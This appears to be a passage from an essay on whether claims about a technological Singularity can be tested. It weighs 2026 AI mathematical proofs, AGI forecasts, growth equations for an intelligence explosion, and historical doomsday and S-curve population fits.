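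The dispute over the Yang–Mills problem is about whether OpenAI proved the required statement. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a property called a mass gap. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI had convened said on 10 November that they were satisfied with its existence proof. The proof does not cover the mass gap. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the existence part is also inadequate. The official problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory, and he says OpenAI produced that excluded kind. If he is right, Lean has correctly checked a theorem that does not meet the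 problem's requirements, even for existence.

Lean covers only about 42 per cent of the main results in the 700 manuscripts from October. Infobae reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error, and that others needed corrections because mistakes had invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or repairable. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without them, readers cannot work out how often the model succeeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked the AI proof from October of this weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes it easier for human readers to follow.

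AI systems have solved, or helped to solve, problems that no one had been able to solve. On the Riemann hypothesis, AI helped a person rather than working alone. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then, in his words, "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. This looks more like Vinge's intelligence amplification, which he illustrated with a PhD using a good workstation, than like Good's ultraintelligent machine. But it is an odd kind of amplification, because Alpöge cannot explain parts of his own result.

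People working without AI may not have been far behind. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shared with other mathematicians months earlier. Those mathematicians are still working through it.

Outside mathematics the shortfalls are easier to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the longest tasks, measured by the time people need for them, that a system can complete 80 per cent of the time. Todd says the figure reached three hours in April 2026, so even the best system that month failed about one time in five on tasks that long. The quality of the October manuscripts also varied widely. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger sent them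 to him.

AI's success in mathematics may also be a misleading guide to how well it can do other work. In mathematics, a model can try thousands of bad arguments and keep the one that passes a checker, but no such checker exists for a business plan or a eulogy. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of systems that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weaker evidence of general ability than most people would have guessed.

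Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived depends on how much weight a person gives to mathematics. AGI usually means a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Todd thinks AI is "arguably" already beyond human-level problem solving in mathematics, but he doesn't extend this to everything else. The Archive states that general intelligence "is not solved today". Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result that people had named in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI, and compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of 15 per cent enriched uranium. Such a stockpile would be alarming, but 15 per cent is below weapons grade, so even his comparison puts the worst in the future.

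His claim about the canary is also weaker than it sounds. In the best-known example, from 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. The AI in that example is a superintelligence, but this does not show that only a superintelligence could prove the hypothesis.

On Good's standard, then, ARRIVAL has not happened by December 2026. Vinge has four years left.

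### What the dates refer to

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who question it and some people in writing cannot reliably tell them apart. This forecast meets every requirement for being testable, because Kurzweil has bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor under written terms that provide for a panel of judges. He puts the Singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. It is hard to imagine how anyone would measure that. Since Kurzweil made both forecasts, the sixteen years between them come entirely from the choice of event.

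The choice of statistic also affects how much a forecast seems to have changed. In April 2025, the research group AI Futures published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent within 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that a revised model, published at the end of December 2025, gave 2034 for superintelligence. The seven-year gap between these dates overstates the delay. The project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. Todd explains that 2027 was the mode, the most likely year. The median, the year by which the event has an even chance of happening, is later whenever a forecaster allows for a long tail of late dates.

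Todd, drawing on a later update from the group, says progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would take 36 to 46, ending between spring 2028 and early 2029. The calculation is rough because the scenario relies on AI to speed up AI research, so a small early lag could grow. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027, but this is a claim about the earliest plausible date and cannot be compared with a median.

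In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium problem. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. Setting aside the disputed claims about fluids and forces, the Riemann proof came in 2026, almost three decades before the median forecast. Differing definitions do not explain this error, because the researchers and the optimists had the same kind of event in mind.

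Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Whether this has happened depends on who judges the solution. It has if a certified Lean proof is enough, but if the Clay institute has to recognise the solution, the two-year wait makes that impossible by the deadline. Even if it has happened, one such event would not prove the superforecasters wrong, since things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten. Todd's broader comparison is better evidence. The superforecasters repeatedly underestimated progress on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about benchmarks and revenue, as did most of the experts it surveyed, to a lesser degree. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in employment and economic output.

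Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier view, but he also reports his own misses. The Archive has the opposite bias, because it lists only predictions that have failed or are still open. Both could be right about their own periods, since forecasters were too optimistic for decades and then too cautious for about eighteen months. Todd says his forecasts improved once he accepted that the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so the approach to the Singularity, if that is what this is, has so far surprised forecasters without becoming unpredictable.

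### Claims, tests and readings in December 2026

| Claim | Observable | What would count against it | Present reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will surpass people some day | One superhuman machine | Nothing, since there is no deadline | Cannot fail |
| ARRIVAL by 2030, on Good's standard | A machine that far surpasses the best people at every intellectual activity | Any intellectual activity at which people still match it when 2031 begins | Not met, with four years left |
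| AI can help solve problems that defeated all experts | Proofs that independent people and programs have checked | Errors, or a proof of the wrong statement | Met for the Riemann hypothesis; disputed for Yang–Mills |
| RUNAWAY | The time each AI system needs to build a better one without people | Intervals that stay the same or grow | Untested, because no such series of intervals exists |
| HORIZON, in its milder form | The accuracy of forecasts about the world after ARRIVAL | Forecasts as accurate as those for earlier periods | Untestable before ARRIVAL |
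| Vinge's sign of approach: automation of ever higher-level jobs | Employment in skilled occupations | Stable employment while AI keeps improving | Tasks have changed; no large effect on employment |
| Vinge's sign of failure: falling demand for hardware | Sales of computing hardware and of services that run on it | Demand that keeps growing | Contradicted by AI companies' revenue |

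## What would a literal intelligence explosion be in mathematics?

No AI system has yet built a better one without people, so nobody can measure whether the intervals between such systems shrink, as RUNAWAY requires. But anyone can calculate what would follow if they did. The result depends on a few assumptions about how each gain affects the next, and people who disagree about the Singularity have often calculated correctly from different assumptions.

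### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let I stand for the ability of the best AI systems, and suppose that these systems do all the research on their successors. The better they are, the faster ability rises. The simplest equation for this is

dI/dt = c·I^p

The left-hand side is the rate at which ability rises. The constant c sets the pace, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the rate depends on the ability already reached. If ability doubles, the rate doubles when p is 1, less than doubles when p is between 0 and 1, and more than doubles when p is above 1.

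To solve the equation, add up the time that each small gain takes. For a starting ability I₀ and any p other than 1, the result is

I^(1−p) = I₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·c·t

If p is below 1, ability grows as a power of time. When p is 0.5, for example, it eventually grows roughly as the square of the time. Ability has no upper limit, but its percentage growth falls every year. If p is exactly 1, ability grows exponentially, following I = I₀·e^(ct).

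If p is above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, so the right-hand side shrinks steadily and reaches zero at the time

t* = I₀^(1−p) / (c·(p−1))

The left-hand side is then 1 divided by a positive power of I, which reaches zero only if I becomes infinite. The equation therefore has a finite-time singularity at t*.

Suppose ability starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. Ability initially grows at a rate of 50 per cent a year, whatever the value of p.

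| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After one year the three cases are still too close for a rough measurement to distinguish, but their doubling times differ. When p is 1, every doubling takes 1.39 years. When p is 0.5, the first takes 1.66 years and each later one takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. When p is 1.5, the first takes 1.17 years and each later one takes only 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

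Growth also reaches infinity in finite time when the exponent is only slightly above 1, but that time may be far off. With p = 1.001 and the same starting values, t* is 2,000 years away.

Ability can also grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example dI/dt = I·log(I), whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. This could happen if I is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as that number grows. Toby Ord found that Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularise the Singularity, preferred this form in 2003 and did not expect a mathematical singularity, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

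### Adding up generations

If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The best-known argument for a literal singularity, from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, has this form. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes as the most compelling argument for a singularity. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once AI systems of human ability take over the research, speed doubles every two years of *their* time. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, stays below four years however many terms one adds.

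Yudkowsky later marked his article as obsolete and gave up the argument from hardware trends. The sum is still correct if every doubling requires the same amount of work.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had included money in the calculation. He let the research community grow as its sponsors bought machines that could do the work of computer scientists, and assumed that the price of computing would fall faster as the community grew. Let N be the size of the community, with the human one as 1. His equations then combine into

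dN/dt = A·(N² − 1)/2 + R

R is annual spending divided by the initial price of enough machines to match the human community. He chose A so that, with N fixed at 1, the price of computing would halve every four years. Once N is large, the N² term dominates and growth follows the p = 2 case. N becomes infinite after about 11 years if R is 0.1, after 4.6 years if R is 1, and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01.

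Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point". He did not take it literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer hold. But he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His own equations make this prediction look less safe than he suggested, because the hundredfold growth depends on the last part of the curve, where he expected them to be least reliable. N doubles after about five years and reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, by which time computing would have to be almost 9,000 times cheaper. At the normal rate, that would take more than fifty years.

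Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, considers a different series in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), in which each generation of AI improves by only half as much as the last. If ability starts at 1 and the first gain is 0.5, it rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and the system can improve itself forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

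Yudkowsky's sum and Walsh's are both valid. Yudkowsky adds up times and Walsh adds up gains, so they could both be right about the same machine. If each generation took half as long as the last and gained half as much ability, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, and ability would never exceed twice its starting level.

Ord proves that if AI improves in steps, its ability becomes infinite at a finite date only when the steps take a finite total time and their gains add up to infinity.

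An infinite sum can grow without limit even if its terms keep shrinking. Morris (2013) overlooks this in *A Mathematical Proof of the Singularity*, in a light-hearted argument that inventors will one day run out of things to invent. He assumes that the time between inventions keeps getting shorter and concludes that all possible inventions, though infinite in number, will take a finite time. But if the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the inventors would never finish, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, called the harmonic series, eventually exceeds any number.

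In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his reply to Walsh, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the same series to point out that gains can diminish forever and still add up without limit. But the harmonic series grows extremely slowly, and the total gain takes 12,367 generations to exceed ten times the first one. Yampolskiy has shown that diminishing returns need not put a limit on ability, which is a much weaker claim than that ability would explode.

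The time each generation takes matters more than the growth equation implies, because the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped with the next. But someone or something has to design, train and test a new system before it can do any research. Suppose p is 1.5, as in the last column of the table, but improvements arrive only once a year. Ability is then 8.8 after four years instead of infinite, about 4,100 after eight years and almost 25 million after ten.

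Ord thinks generations will probably have a minimum length. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades, and a better way of training models takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this alone to run out quickly. However short the minimum length is, ability stays finite at every date, though growth can still be fast, as the figures for yearly steps show.

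### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an intelligence explosion as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

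1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line applies only if nothing prevents intelligent systems from using their abilities to create others, as a war, a ban or a lack of interest might. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if Vinge's date is wrong by a hundred years.

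For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to copy it in software. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it faster.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers needs a method that people can easily improve to get a more intelligent system. He expects that machine learning would be such a method. Ordinary human reproduction is not, and neither is copying brains, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

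Walsh objects that this confuses being good at a task with being good at improving oneself. He wrote in 2016 that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that this had not helped them improve their own learning algorithms. People had made those improvements, with difficulty. The example is now dated, because AI systems help write the code for new AI systems. But Walsh's distinction still holds, and a system that helps its designers is some way from being able to replace them.

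Chalmers's third premise is the intelligence explosion itself. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and uses δ for the difference in intelligence between them. The premise then rests on two claims:

- Each machine in the series will create another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ.
- A series of such machines will eventually reach AI++.

The first claim rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

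Walsh's series is incompatible with the first claim. If the first gain is 0.5, δ is 0.5, and the second machine already falls short with a gain of only 0.25. Chalmers considers a similar case himself, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The gains in that series multiply to a total of about 21 per cent. Every machine in it is better than its maker, exactly as Good said, and none is ever superintelligent. (Dropping δ would not save the argument. If each machine only has to be somewhat better than the last, the first claim survives but the second fails.)

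The possibility of such a series shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, but not that real gains would shrink in this way. Chalmers thinks they might well grow, because small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results even among people. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing of importance. But Turing was working on a new kind of machine, while each generation in Chalmers's series has to improve on a design from which its predecessors have already taken the easiest gains. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether the tenth generation would find as much to improve as the first. Thorstad also argues against the proportionality thesis, and economists have tried to measure how quickly research becomes harder.

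Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only until superintelligence is reached. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, that takes 49 generations.

Chalmers may not need the proportionality thesis as he states it. With the starting values used in the table, ability reaches 100 after 3.6 years if p is 1.5, after 9.2 years if p is 1, and after 36 years if p is 0.5. The thesis is false in the slowest case, where doubling the systems' ability makes research only 41 per cent faster, but 36 years is still within his "decades". To block the third premise, critics have to show that the gains add up to too little or take too long, and diminishing returns do not guarantee either.

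### Adding a ceiling

Exponential growth in nature sooner or later runs out of something, such as food or space. To represent this in the growth equation, multiply the right-hand side by a factor that falls to zero as ability approaches a ceiling K:

dI/dt = c·I^p·(1 − I/K)

While I is far below K, the new factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As I approaches K, growth slows toward zero. If p is 1, the result is the logistic curve, the standard S-curve.

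With a ceiling of 10,000 and p at 1.5, ability never becomes infinite. It still passes 1,000 after 3.89 years, less than five days later than without the ceiling. The original equation gives infinite ability at four years. With the ceiling, ability reaches 9,000 about two weeks after that and only then levels off. Someone living through those four years would not notice the ceiling until almost the end.

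If the ceiling is at 2 instead, ability never doubles. Knowing that a ceiling exists is therefore of little use without some idea of its height. The laws of physics set one limit, but progress could stop far below it. Ord's examples of lower limits are the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data on some subjects. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it.

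Chalmers thinks people are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached that limit only recently. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think we are near the limit, but sees equally little reason to think it is far above us. Chess provides some support for Chalmers's view, because the best programs play far better than any person ever has, but it is only one skill, and people never needed to be good at it to survive.

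### The objection from infinity

Critics sometimes dismiss the Singularity by arguing that no real quantity becomes infinite. They are right that the equation with p above 1 and no ceiling cannot describe a physical quantity all the way to t*, so their objection refutes any prediction of infinite computing speed or infinitely many researchers on a particular date.

Few people seem to expect infinite change in finite time. Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines a singularity that way, but he thinks physics will probably rule out a strict one. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinity. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines a singularity without an infinity, as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", with each generation creating a more intelligent one.

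The objection does not refute RUNAWAY, which could be true for a long but finite time. If the equation in the worked case holds for 3.9 years and then fails completely, ability will have reached 1,600 times its starting level without anything becoming infinite.

Progress could be disruptive without following such an extreme curve. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times faster and has no other effect. The growth curve would keep its shape, but people would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

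Critics can use the infinity more effectively against forecasts. Since the equation must fail at some point before t*, a forecaster who relies on it has to explain why it won't fail much earlier. In the worked case, ability is only 4 after two years, halfway to t*. If the equation fails then, ability will have grown only fourfold by the time the forecast stops being reliable.

### Is intelligence one number?

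All these calculations also assume that intelligence can be measured by a single quantity I. Some AI systems can prove famous theorems but struggle to plan a wedding, so it would be hard to give them one score.

Hutter argues that people who talk about an explosion of intelligence often describe an explosion of speed. He imagines a society of simulated people whose computer becomes faster. If everything in the simulation speeds up equally, the inhabitants notice no change inside it. Their thoughts, conversations and discoveries are the same as before, though the outside world, if they can see it, seems to slow down. If the computer's speed became infinite at some date, their endless future would happen before then, and none of them would be any cleverer. Using a larger computer to run more people would not make any individual more intelligent either.

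Yudkowsky's halving series leads to infinitely fast researchers and Solomonoff's equation to infinitely many of them, but neither produces an infinite intelligence. To get one, Chalmers adds the premise that each new machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last as well as twice as fast. Recent economic models don't produce an infinite intelligence either. Ord notes that they often measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, so they describe an explosion in the supply of labour.

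Yampolskiy doubts that speed and intelligence are so separate. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind would not reach a human insight however fast it ran, and Walsh uses the same idea against the Singularity. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has tried the experiment. He also notes that an Intel 286, a 1980s computer chip, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison is weak because the chip would be running a program somebody had already written, whereas nobody knows whether a dog's brain contains anything that would let it play chess if it ran for long enough.

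Even if everyone agreed on which of two systems is more intelligent, they would still need to agree on the size of the difference. Hutter favours a measure based on a system's average success across all the environments it could face, with more weight on the simpler ones. This measure runs from 0 to 1, so infinite intelligence is impossible by definition.

Hutter shows that a change of scale can easily produce an infinity. Suppose chess programs improve steadily until one plays perfectly, and perfect play scores 1. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) gives 10 for a program that scored 0.9, 100 for one that scored 0.99, and infinity for perfect play. The new scores have a finite-time singularity, even though the programs are the same and their progress was steady. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible.

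Engineers routinely use some measures of this kind. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine never fails, even though its reliability has only risen from nearly 100 per cent to 100 per cent. Similarly, METR's estimate of the longest tasks an AI system can complete would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses. So a measured quantity can become infinite without anything impossible happening, and without the system being good at other kinds of work.

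Walsh points out that exponential growth also depends on the scale, because it becomes linear if one measures the logarithm. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. If programs gain 400 Elo points every decade, their ratings grow linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, improving tenfold each decade.

A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the measure. If a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm. The growth exponent can still change, however. In the example where p is 1.5, measuring the square of ability gives a p of 1.25, although it still becomes infinite after four years. A measured exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted.

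One version of Chalmers's argument doesn't treat intelligence as a single quantity. It needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, where better programmers create better ones. Any other ability that rises with programming will then explode too, which he finds more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. This version is easier to defend, but its conclusion covers only the abilities that rise together. It could be sound and Good's ultraintelligent machine still not exist, if machines became superhuman at programming and mathematics while people remained better at negotiating treaties.

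## Can growth curves predict a singularity or rule one out?

Several researchers have fitted equations with a growth exponent above 1 to historical records and calculated the date when the fitted quantity becomes infinite. The best-known of these dates, Friday, 13 November 2026, came from an equation for world population.

### The population formula of 1960

Animals in a crowded field compete for food, so their numbers usually grow more slowly as the field fills up. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different. Because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might look after itself better and therefore grow by a higher percentage each year. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

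N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people, t is the date in years, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. The power is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the time left until that date halves. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it corresponds to a p of about 2 in the growth equation dI/dt = c·I^p. The population estimates typically differed from the formula by about 7 per cent, a close fit for two thousand years of patchy records.

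The table compares the formula's values for 1 July of each year with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For thirty years the formula underestimated the world's population, but professional projections underestimated it by more. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth was consistently more accurate than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s.

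Accounts differ on when the formula failed. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says the world population fell below the formula's prediction around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. Both dates are reasonable, because the growth rate fell below the predicted rate well before the total fell below the predicted total. The formula's annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026, which gives 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2 per cent in 1977 and 3.8 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. The population was still above the predicted total at that point, and took almost twenty years to fall below it. By 2026 it was growing by 0.83 per cent a year, according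 to the UN figures in El Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026).

The formula is wrong even allowing for the date's margin of error of five and a half years. If we move doomsday to 2032 and keep the other constants the same, the formula still gives 31 billion people for July 2026.

Von Foerster did not expect the world to end on the date he forecast, 13 November, which was his birthday. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected some social, biological or ecological limit to intervene. The 1960 paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on the population growing as it had for two thousand years. To prevent that growth, the paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for keeping the population constant. In 1960 this would have meant halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family.

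Something close to this has happened without any such mechanism. SciTechDaily puts the birth rate at slightly under half its 1960 level, and El Balad gives an average of 2.23 children per woman. Better living standards seem to have caused much of the decline.

The arithmetic was therefore sound, but the condition failed, and the formula gave no way to predict when that would happen. The paper argued that technology had kept up with population for more than a hundred generations, so it would probably do so for three more. It also calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within thirty years, and Charlemagne to within three hundred. A predicted date that stays roughly the same for a thousand years looks very well supported, but it would have looked equally well supported in 1970, just before growth began to slow.

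They were more cautious about extending the formula into the past. It puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, and they treated this as a joke. Birchenall gives an example in the other direction, in which someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic population growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

### How well does the past fix the date?

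Even a good fit may leave the date very uncertain. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that population and economic output had both grown faster than exponentially for most of recorded history, and that both were compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. But *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) points out that they had tried three singular years, 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found a suitable power for each, between 0.88 and 1.14. Another analysis, *End of the world in 2026?*, gets a reasonable fit with a date near 2100 and a power of 1.17. Since a small change in the power can offset a change of decades in the date, the historical record is not enough to choose between these dates.

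The 2025 paper's own best fit has its singularity in 2030, although it smooths out the peak so that the population stays finite. The physicist Victor Yakovenko gets the same year from data going back to 10,000 BCE. But his *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds that the population grew exponentially at first, and hyperbolically only from around 1700. If he is right, the pattern von Foerster saw in two thousand years of data holds only for about the last three hundred.

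Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed by the time they wrote. They interpreted the slowdown as the start of a transition to a new regime, since the growth curve of a real system would round off before reaching the singularity. That is possible, but it makes their claim hard to test, because they could read faster growth as the approach of the singularity and slower growth as the start of the transition.

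### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast is based on exponential growth, so its date cannot be the point where a growth curve becomes infinite. According to his law of accelerating returns, set out in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), each stage of an evolutionary process creates tools that speed up the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, for example, and now use computers to design better ones. He concludes that the power and cheapness of information technology grow exponentially, and that even the percentage growth rate slowly rises.

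Calling this a law is generous, because the remaining problems may get harder faster than the tools improve.

An exponential curve has no point where slow growth turns into an explosion. Kurzweil also writes about the "knee" of the curve, where this seems to happen, but its position depends on the range of the graph. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a graph covering ten years, the vertical axis reaches 1,024, and the curve seems to take off around year seven. On a graph covering twenty years, the axis reaches about a million, the value at year seven is too small to see, and the curve seems to take off around year seventeen. The knee always appears about three doublings from the right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line and has no knee.

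Kurzweil instead bases the date 2045 on a threshold, the point at which the computing power added each year is a billion times that of all human brains. He estimates that a human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, which gives 10^26 for ten billion people. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, it will add 10^35 calculations per second each year, which meets the threshold.

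Two of these steps are guesses about the future and one is a guess about the brain, but the factor of a billion is a choice, so someone could accept all of Kurzweil's curves and still reject his date. If computing per dollar doubled every year, a threshold of a million times the human total would move the date to 2035, and a threshold of a trillion times would move it to 2055.

### How early can anyone see a ceiling?

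By contrast, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis declares in a heading of *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that there are no exponentials, only S-curves. He argues that all natural growth eventually slows as it approaches a ceiling, and that the exponential trends that impress Kurzweil are the early parts of S-curves.

Even if he is right about every one of them, it is difficult to say when they will bend. The table compares three versions of a quantity that starts at 1 and initially doubles every year: one with no ceiling, one with a ceiling of a million and one with a ceiling of a thousand.

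| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,728 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 511,856 | 999 |

After five years, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is only 3 per cent below the exponential, and the other S-curve is indistinguishable from it. After ten years, the curve with the lower ceiling is halfway to that ceiling.

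When an S-curve has reached a fraction f of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by f/(1 − f) of the S-curve's value. The gap is 1 per cent at one-hundredth of the ceiling, 11 per cent at a tenth and 100 per cent at half. If measurements are only accurate to 7 per cent, like von Foerster's fit, forecasters can't detect the bend until the curve has reached about a fifteenth of its ceiling. In practice it takes longer, because they must estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate can hide the beginning of a bend.

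Modis fitted two S-curves to world population. One, fitted to data from 1900 to 2009, stays below 10 billion until at least 2100. The other, fitted to data from the time of Christ to 2000, rises to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion by 2700, though he gives that figure an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. The two ceilings differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

He nevertheless tries to use the S-curve to set a limit on future growth. He suggests that Kurzweil's knee, if it means anything, is the moment when a growing technology starts to have a serious impact on society. In his examples, this happens when the technology has reached between 7 and 13 per cent of its ceiling, so it would then grow at most fourteenfold. He thinks that is too little for a singularity.

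But he can calculate those percentages only because he has fitted a ceiling to each example. If a technology's ceiling is unknown, its impact on society does not show how much growth is left. His lower limit rests partly on a comparison with trees, which are vulnerable to rabbits until they reach a tenth of their final height. Computers could have changed the world at a millionth of their eventual power without anyone being able to tell.

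### What happened to Modis's forecasts?

To his credit, Modis made forecasts that people can check. The best concerned AIDS in the United States. From data up to 1988, he projected that the disease's share of all deaths would level off at 2.3 per cent in the late 1990s. It had essentially done so by 1995, at a time when many forecasts were catastrophic. But the epidemic was probably already more than a third of the way to that ceiling in 1988, so the bend in the curve was much easier to see than it would have been at 1 per cent of the way.

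His forecasts about technology and the economy have been less accurate. He wrote that the "Internet rush" was over and that internet use would level off for the time being at 72 per cent of the population in the United States, and at not much above 67 per cent in the European Union and 33 per cent in the rest of the world. He expected a decade of slow growth before a new S-curve could begin. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that tracks internet use, counted about 1 billion users in 2005 and 5.5 billion in 2024, or 68 per cent of humanity. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU was online by 2024, more than 60 per cent of people elsewhere must have been online too.

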